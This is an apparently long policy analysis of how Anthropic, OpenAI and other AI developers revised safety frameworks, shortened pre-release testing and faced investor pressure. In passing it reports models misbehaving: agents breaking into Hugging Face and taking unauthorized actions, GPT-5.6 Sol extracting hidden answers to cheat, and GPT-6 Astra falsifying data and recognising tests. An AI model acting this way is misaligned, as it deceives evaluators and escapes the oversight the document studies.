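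Anthropic's extra rules for decisions based on marginal risk apply when it judges the risk from AI across the industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that others impose that risk anyway. It must then report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to press for regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in who sits on the board, must approve the Risk Report along with the chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy.

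These rules expose the argument to more scrutiny than OpenAI's clause does. They don't cap the total, so the ratchet could still operate, but readers of successive reports would be more likely to notice it.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. Williams and Freund say Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy's own wording was a little less direct, stating that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models outgrew its safety procedures (quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*).

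A note to that policy already contained an exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. This exception had little to do with ordinary commercial competition.

The October 2024 version had a much broader exception, which a rival company could trigger, whereas the 2023 note had imagined something more like a war. If another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It reasoned that the marginal risk from its own models would be small because the danger would already exist. Anthropic said that in this case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US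 government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still opened with its main promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic also relaxed some details of its policy without reference to competitors. In 2024 it replaced several specific testing requirements with more general ones. In May 2025 it decided that its third level of security need not protect against sophisticated insiders, and later that month it activated that level for the first time. It explained that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, which someone was more likely to achieve with a clever prompt than by stealing the model. That argument about risk is reasonable, but the change also shows that a developer can lower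 a standard without a competitor clause by amending its policy.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed the general promise to hold back until its own safeguards were adequate. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) first listed the old policy's achievements: it had pushed the company to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic then gave three reasons for changing the policy.

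The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the result was also ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

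Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation.

The third reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

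The third reason is the most persuasive, but it also shows how much Anthropic gave up. A company that promises not to proceed without a safeguard has promised to stop if that safeguard is impossible. Ambiguous tests are a weaker reason, because a company can treat a model as dangerous when its test results are unclear, as Anthropic says it did.

Anthropic also made the change before the problem arose. It warns in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, but it concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". OpenAI's clause at least requires the company to confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system before relaxing its own safeguards.

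In its current policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to its change log, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2.

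### The three scenarios in version 3.4

An appendix to the policy describes what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. Two involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
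- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay anything.

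If Anthropic led by four months, the first commitment could delay it by up to about four months. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team can take more precautions the further ahead it is. The second commitment provides the kind of assurance that makes waiting worthwhile in one version of the two-developer example. A rival that wants Anthropic to be careful can encourage this by showing that it is careful too.

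However, neither commitment to delay covers what is probably the most likely situation. If Anthropic, OpenAI and a careless third company were all within three months of one another, Anthropic would have no significant lead and not every competitor would have strong safeguards, so neither commitment would apply. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

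Anthropic could answer that this is where pausing alone would achieve least, since the careless company would carry on. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but that is a much weaker promise than a commitment to pause. Each commitment applies only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so uncertainty makes it easier for the company to carry on. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information and have to use its judgement.

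### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic soon had to apply the new policy. It had set a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which a model meets if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the usual rate, as long as automation is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

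Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double that rate, a year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

In July 2026 Anthropic changed the definition so that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Its August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that METR calculated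 a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

Zinner compares three versions of the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, and explained that it was basing this on its forecasts for future models and the general pace of its research, not on the performance of existing models.

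The declaration counts against any suspicion that Anthropic had changed the definition to avoid the threshold. Acting on a forecast is also sensible, because by the time test results show that progress has doubled, the research behind it is already over. But outsiders can't judge the forecast. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted its predictions for future models, which Anthropic said it did to avoid helping other developers.

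At this threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious security research, which it calls "moonshot" projects;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
- find ways around its own safeguards better than the outside participants in its reward programmes can;
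- publish Risk Reports on all this, which at least one independent expert party reviews.

Anthropic had made some progress by early December. It had launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on October 6, almost three months early, the company met its goal of outperforming outside participants, after comparing an automated system with them on Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. METR had reviewed one section of the August report. In mid-November, Zinner still described the comprehensive logs as a plan. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more.

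These plans do not include a pause. Under the version in force until February, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards it considered adequate. It may now continue while it works on its list, though it recommends much more for the industry. At this threshold, it thinks a developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by the most powerful states nor any employee, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has said publicly that it can't promise to meet that standard alone.

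Anthropic's actions have gone further than its commitments. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that it moved staff to security work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. The Straits Times reports that the six-week delay in the autumn, which Anthropic says no incident prompted, helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

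If American companies are typically three months apart, a six-week delay uses up almost half of that lead. That is a real sacrifice, and it shows that Anthropic sometimes holds back when no rule forces it to. But the company decides when to hold back and for how long, so competitors and the public can't rely on it to do so again.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers also take account of competitors, though in different ways. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind describes its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

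The link to competitors is less obvious in Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome if the company could not reduce the risk enough. The word "uniquely" makes marginal risk part of the threshold itself, so if a rival's model already enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable it.

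xAI set numerical targets in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. One was for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as questions about making biological weapons. A target like that stays the same whatever competitors do, which protects it from the ratchet. But it may still be too lax, since a determined attacker who could rephrase a request a hundred times might get several answers.

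| Developer and text | How competitors matter | If a rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Permission to relax | It may lower its safeguards if it meets four conditions |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Refusal to commit alone, with some promises to match rivals | It has no duty to delay unless it has a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Refusal to commit alone | It may decide not to adopt its recommended safeguards |
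| Meta, 2025 | Marginal risk built into the threshold | Its own model may no longer count as uniquely dangerous |
| xAI, 2025 | None in its numerical targets | The targets stay the same |

Since SB 53 took effect in California, a company's legal obligations may differ from what it wrote in 2025.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments in the February rewrite of the policy, including one not to move ahead if that was dangerous. In a second post, Mowshowitz says this broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. For example, someone might have taken a job at Anthropic because they believed it would stop if its safeguards fell behind.

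Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the change, had already defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the day of the release. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to the mast, like Odysseus.

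The notes in the 2023 and 2024 policies support Karnofsky's reading to some extent, although the 2023 note covered only an extreme emergency. But staff seem to have given a different impression in person. One commenter on the post recalled that, in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment and invited the commenter to hold the company to it. The commenter said this complaint did not apply to Karnofsky. This is one person's recollection, but it helps explain why some people felt misled by a company whose notes had allowed exceptions.

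Williams and Freund defend the rewrite by arguing that candour is better than a promise the company would not keep. If governments and the public expect a developer to stop, they may prepare less for what happens when it doesn't. The argument is sound if Anthropic would have broken the promise anyway. But a public promise can also make a company behave better, because breaking it is embarrassing, and Anthropic credits the old policy with this effect. It now hopes that public goals will have the same effect, although it calls them "not hard commitments". Anthropic completed one goal early, which is mildly encouraging, but it chooses goals it thinks it can achieve, so this is weak evidence that it would accept a costly delay.

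When Anthropic filed to sell shares, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would accept outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down on its own. The training delay and the 14-day wait that Amodei announced a month later partly contradict this prediction.

Anthropic's 14-day wait did not satisfy critics who want the company to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that Claude would need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability once AI began improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step, and has said that Anthropic may lengthen it. Two weeks is short compared with what he recommends for everyone.

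Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports a more fundamental criticism from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI development, and its chair, Max Tegmark. In November they criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Better conditions for continuing development would not resolve their objection. Amodei answers such objections by saying that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company has set no threshold for reaching that conclusion.

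### Comparison with "reasonably practicable"

The standard in British safety law also depends partly on cost, through the test of gross disproportion, so competitor clauses are not unusual merely for taking a company's safety costs into account.

Risks differ in how much a competitor's behaviour affects them. If a factory's rival removes the guards from its machines, the factory's own machines are just as likely to take off a worker's hand as before. The factory may lose customers to the cheaper rival, but its duty to its workers stays the same. The same reasoning should apply to an AI developer whose agents might escape and cause damage.

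Misuse is a harder case. If a filter costs $20 million a year and attackers can get the same help from a rival's unfiltered model, the filter might prevent so little harm that its cost would be grossly disproportionate. A court using the British test could conceivably agree with the developer, but the developer would have to prove its case, and a prosecutor could bring experts to dispute the evidence. OpenAI's clause instead requires that the company's own leadership be satisfied, and Anthropic's requires that its executives, its board and the Trust be satisfied. In Europe the Commission could also challenge that judgement.

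Under British law, once one firm shows that a new guard works at a modest price, its rivals will struggle to convince a court that fitting the guard is not reasonably practicable. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguards is similar, but Anthropic, rather than a court, decides whether the cost is comparable and whether its effort was significant.

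## Shortened time for testing before release

A capability threshold works only if testers notice when a model crosses it. A developer can therefore weaken its safety framework without changing it, by giving testers too little time. Current and former staff have accused OpenAI of this since 2024, and published documents now contain enough dates to check part of the accusation.

The evaluation window is the time testers have with a near-final model before the company decides whether to release or use it. The definition includes use because companies run new models internally well before customers get them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test.

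### Days, hours, access and version

News reports usually give the length of a testing period in calendar days, which doesn't show how much work the testers do. Ten people working eight-hour days put in 400 hours in a five-day week, which would take two people five weeks.

What the testers can see also matters. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time, access to the model and information about it separately. With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with the reasoning it writes out first. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. White-box access lets testers examine the whole model and retrain it. Developers can also vary how much they tell testers about the model's training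 data, its safeguards and their own test results.

Finally, the model tested may differ from the one released. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Testers who start early get an early checkpoint, and a dangerous ability may appear only in a later one. Their results may then be accurate for that checkpoint but not apply to the released model. Similarly, the permit that Piper Alpha's night crew found covered the pump but not its missing valve.

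A developer can often improve one of these by making another worse. For example, starting tests earlier gives testers more days, but the model they test is less like the final one.

### Work that cannot be hurried

Testers first connect the model to the software that runs their tests and check that everything works. They then run automated tests, ask experts to try to get dangerous help from the model, and read records of what it did. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that a poor setup hid it, so they adjust the setup and try again. If they find a flaw, the developer changes the model or its filters, and the testers test the new version.

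Extra computers speed up automated test runs, but they help much less when one step has to wait for another, as when testers must find a fault before they can test a repair. Laboratory studies with human volunteers, like the trial Anthropic supported, take even longer.

Interpreting the results can also be slow. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR had the final checkpoint and the model's raw reasoning, but it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

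METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. So a tester with the right version and good access can still fail to get a reliable measurement.

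### The chance of finding a flaw

A simple model shows how much the length of testing can affect the chance of finding a serious flaw. Suppose testers take 20 days on average to find the flaw, and their chance of finding it is the same each day until they do. The probability that they find it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/20).

| Testing | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 22% |
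| 5 days with twice the effective effort | 39% |
| 20 days | 63% |
| 60 days | 95% |

If testers have as long as it takes on average to find a flaw, they will still miss it more than a third of the time, because some searches take much longer than average.

The same model can estimate how reassuring a clean test result is. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its AI model has such a flaw, five days of testing that find nothing should lower that to 44%, and sixty days should lower it to about 5%. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's report that it found no serious flaw unless the developer also states how long and how hard its testers looked.

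The model ignores preparation time, so it overstates the chance of finding the flaw, especially in short windows. If testers spend their first three days setting up, a five-day window leaves two days of searching and a 10% chance of finding the flaw. In a 20-day window, the same setup time lowers the chance only from 63% to 57%.

It also overstates how much long testing windows help. Testers try their best ideas first, so the fiftieth day will probably reveal less than the fifth. They may also never find some flaws with the access they have. If half of all serious flaws are undetectable for this reason, 60 days of testing will find about 48% of all serious flaws, not 95%. The figure for doubled effort is optimistic too, since a second team may repeat the first team's work. Finding a flaw also doesn't help if the company has no time left to fix it.

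### OpenAI's testing time from GPT-4 to GPT-5

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. According to the newspaper's sources, the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

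Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, had left that May and complained publicly that the company put products ahead of safety, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. His criticism is more credible than an anonymous complaint because he made it under his own name, but it concerned general priorities and gave no testing dates.

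The Financial Times published a more detailed accusation in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess models. They also said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares the few days with six months for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". A personal summary of the report, *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, adds that testers often worked on earlier versions instead of the final models.

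Many outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they all relied on the same eight people. Eight is a fair number of sources for this kind of report, though readers can't tell which models these people tested or how much of the company's testing they saw.

According to METR's report on GPT-4.5, of which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy, METR received an earlier checkpoint a week before the model's release in February 2025. This matches the Financial Times's reporting on both the time allowed for testing and the version tested, but only for one outside tester. OpenAI's own staff may have had longer.

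Six months is also a demanding standard. Testers of GPT-4 probably had to invent many methods that later testers could reuse, so some of the reduction may reflect efficiency. Testing time also did not shrink with every release. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, according to the copy of its report in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. OpenAI may have allowed more time partly in response to the public criticism, or because GPT-5 was a bigger release.

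### Late and missing safety reports

Some releases came without a safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI announced its new Preparedness Framework and promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". The two statements are consistent only because OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models.

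Other reports came out after the models they covered. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card in August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later.

A company that publishes no safety report may still have tested the model without writing up the results, or decided that an earlier model's results still applied. When OpenAI released o3-pro without a separate system card in 2025, its former policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that if the company had skipped a full assessment because little had changed, it should say so. OpenAI did say so for a more powerful setting of GPT-5 that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel. It stated that it had not repeated its safety tests for that setting and explained why it considered the existing results sufficient. Outsiders can dispute that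 reasoning, which they could not do for GPT-4.1 because it had no system card.

California's SB 53 requires a report with each new frontier model but sets no minimum time for testing, so a developer can issue the report on time before testing is finished. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was still running follow-up experiments. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute wanted to know whether Astra attacked targets outside its instructions only when it correctly reasoned that they were simulated. If so, the attacks would be much weaker evidence that Astra would attack real ones.

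OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after release, because it had set up the test incorrectly. To its credit, it published the correction, but testers are more likely to catch such mistakes before a release if they have time to check their work.

### Outside testers in 2025 and 2026

Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers get anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

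METR had longer to test two Anthropic models in 2026, with 10 business days for each. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) also had access to the model's visible reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and supplemented this with its own tests. The information probably let METR make a better judgement than two weeks of testing alone would have, but it also made METR more dependent on Anthropic. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks.

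OpenAI allowed Apollo three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and Apollo could read the model's reasoning for only two of them.

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | METR | Access one week before release |
| GPT-5, 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Apollo and the UK institute | Less than a week each |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
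| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

These figures show no steady trend. They cover different testers looking for different things, so they don't show which company is more careful either.

Testers may also learn less about each new model in the same number of days. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a minimal set of tasks, including 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find the upper limit of the model's abilities quickly. METR could not find that limit, and the model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities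 are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

Testing a model earlier gives its developer more time to act on the results, but the longer the developer keeps changing the model afterward, the less the results apply to the version it finally uses. METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 shows this trade-off. The observations METR (2026) published on November 9 dated from September 23, 47 days earlier. Anthropic had plenty of time to act on them, but they concerned a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early".

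METR later saw far more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, again to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Companies also review what the testers publish. Anthropic could edit METR's summaries of its models before METR signed off on the final text. METR needed OpenAI's approval for the GPT-5.6 Sol report, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. These documents are therefore better evidence of dates than of a model's safety.

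In September, OpenAI said that outside groups could assess its models during training, but it had not named any partners or set terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Starting during training could add weeks to the testing period without delaying the release. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise.

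### Automated tests

OpenAI's main answer to complaints about testing time is that it has automated more of its testing. In April 2025 it said that it could improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests had to keep up. It had built a growing set of automated tests and still used slower expert studies to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

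The number of days spent on testing doesn't show how much testing was done, because automation can do a lot of work in a few days. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. No team of people could have done that by hand in a short time.

Repeating a test many times doesn't help if the model can tell it is a test. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement, and Astra's true rate in that task is probably between 0.1% and 0.3%. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the limited time for testing, low rates of misbehaviour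 were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Running the same task another 10,000 times would not show how Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. Someone has to design a more realistic task and check that the model takes it for real work, which is slower than repeating an existing test. In the detection example, automation greatly raises the daily chance of finding flaws that existing tests look for, but may barely change the chance of finding other kinds.

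### Staged release

Developers can also argue that real use reveals flaws no test would find. OpenAI restricted Astra's use inside the company before making it more widely available to staff. On launch day it gave the model to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow "over the coming days", according to *GPT-6 Astra*.

The argument is strong for rare failures that do limited damage. If a flaw appears once in a million uses, 10,000 test runs have a 1% chance of revealing it, while 10 million real uses would produce about ten cases. OpenAI hosts the model itself, so it can change or withdraw it.

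Staged release works much less well for finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because the first clear evidence might be an attack. The early stages must also last long enough for someone to notice a problem and act on it. A few days of limited access may reveal crashes and obvious misbehaviour, but probably not a flaw that takes skilled testers 20 days to find.

### Frequent releases

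A long review is harder to fit in when models change every few months. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared 75 days after Astra's. A 60-day review would take up most of that time, though OpenAI can train one model while testers examine another. A minor update also needs less testing than a large advance. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that basic access might be enough for minor updates, while models with step-changes in capability call for the deepest access.

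Anthropic provided unusually direct evidence that a tight schedule can make tests worse. Its early policy required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months (or a fourfold increase in effective computing power). It explained that the shorter cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

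This account comes officially from Anthropic rather than from anonymous sources. The company had an interest in the conclusion, which reduced its obligations. But the explanation is plausible because the same specialists run and improve the tests. It also poses a problem for critics who simply demand more testing, since more rounds can mean shallower ones.

A longer cycle creates a different problem because new models can appear between assessments. Anthropic now publishes its broad Risk Reports every three to six months instead of with each release. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed.

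Anthropic asks outside reviewers of a Risk Report for public comments within 30 days, which is longer than most of the windows in the table. But the reviewers receive the report around the time the board does, after the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy have approved it. Their findings may therefore come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish before the board considers the report.

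### Deadlines that move

A deadline does less harm if the company will postpone it when a model fails a test. If the company will release the model on the planned date regardless, testers can improve the warnings and perhaps the filters, but they cannot stop a dangerous release. OpenAI's early invitations to a GPT-4o launch party suggest that it expected to launch on time, but they don't prove that it would have ignored a bad test result.

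OpenAI has delayed a release for safety testing at least once. In July 2025, Altman postponed the company's open-weight model to finish further safety tests, without setting a new date. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the model back after publishing it. Postponing a release because tests are unfinished requires more of a company than postponing it after a failure.

The difference matters because models fail hurried tests less often. In the detection example, five days of testing would miss the flaw in 78 out of 100 flawed models, and even a company that always postponed a model after a failed test would release those 78 on time. A better rule would hold a model back until testers had finished a plan made before anyone knew how late they were running.

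*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed minimum wait to reduce the pressure. The developer would give an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of one exact version of the model, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to as many as 90. The developer would gain nothing by finishing the tests early, and the hash would show whether it was using the version it had tested. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use a repaired model sooner.

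Under the assumptions in the detection example, testers would have a 39% chance of finding the flaw during a 10-day wait, about 50% during Anthropic's 14-day wait, and 99% during a 90-day wait. These figures assume that people test throughout the wait. A developer could instead leave the model untouched for two weeks and then start using it, so a rule requiring a wait would also have to specify the testing.

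## Investor pressure and company structure

A developer that tests a model for an extra 90 days delays the revenue from it by 90 days. The people who financed the model may object, but this affects the release date only if they have some power over the managers who set it. Investor pressure is the influence that shareholders and creditors have over a company because it needs their votes or money.

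Investors exert pressure most directly through votes. Shareholders elect directors, who can replace a chief executive who keeps delaying model releases. Until Anthropic's listing in November 2026, its preferred shareholders, typically investors from earlier funding rounds, elected one director on their own, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

A company's need for more capital can influence its managers without a shareholder vote. If a company plans to raise money in June and a new model would increase its share price, its managers have a reason to release the model in May, even if no investor asks them to. Investors can also attach conditions to their money. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages, as Anthropic received and deployed its chips.

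Managers and staff who own shares also lose money when the price falls. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held about 240 million ordinary shares at the time of the filing. At the closing price of $88.91 on November 20, each stake was worth about $21 billion, so a 10% fall would cost each co-founder about $2 billion on paper. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal incentive to keep the price up, though a lower price would also leave less for the causes they support. A falling price can also make it harder to keep researchers, because a rival can offer them shares that are rising.

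Fixed spending commitments may be the strongest source of financial pressure. A developer signs contracts for computing power years ahead and has to pay whether or not it has a new model to sell. If the contracts are large enough, only fast revenue growth or more outside capital will cover them. The British government was in a somewhat similar position in the 1970s, when it needed North Sea oil revenue quickly.

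### Anthropic's listing and its spending commitments

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven chip and computing companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold stock.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to figures that Mowshowitz cites, or about $67 billion a year. The commitments due in those twelve months therefore slightly exceed a year's revenue at that rate.

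Anthropic can still afford to delay a model release for a while. By Mowshowitz's account, it had about $131 billion on hand in late October. The proceeds of the listing bring that to roughly $248 billion, three and a half times what falls due in the first year. Anthropic therefore does not have to release a model early to pay its near-term bills, so the listing probably reduced the pressure to do so in the short run.

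In the long run, however, Anthropic has in effect bet that it will grow very fast. If it spent all $248 billion on its commitments, it would still owe about $650 billion, nearly ten years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

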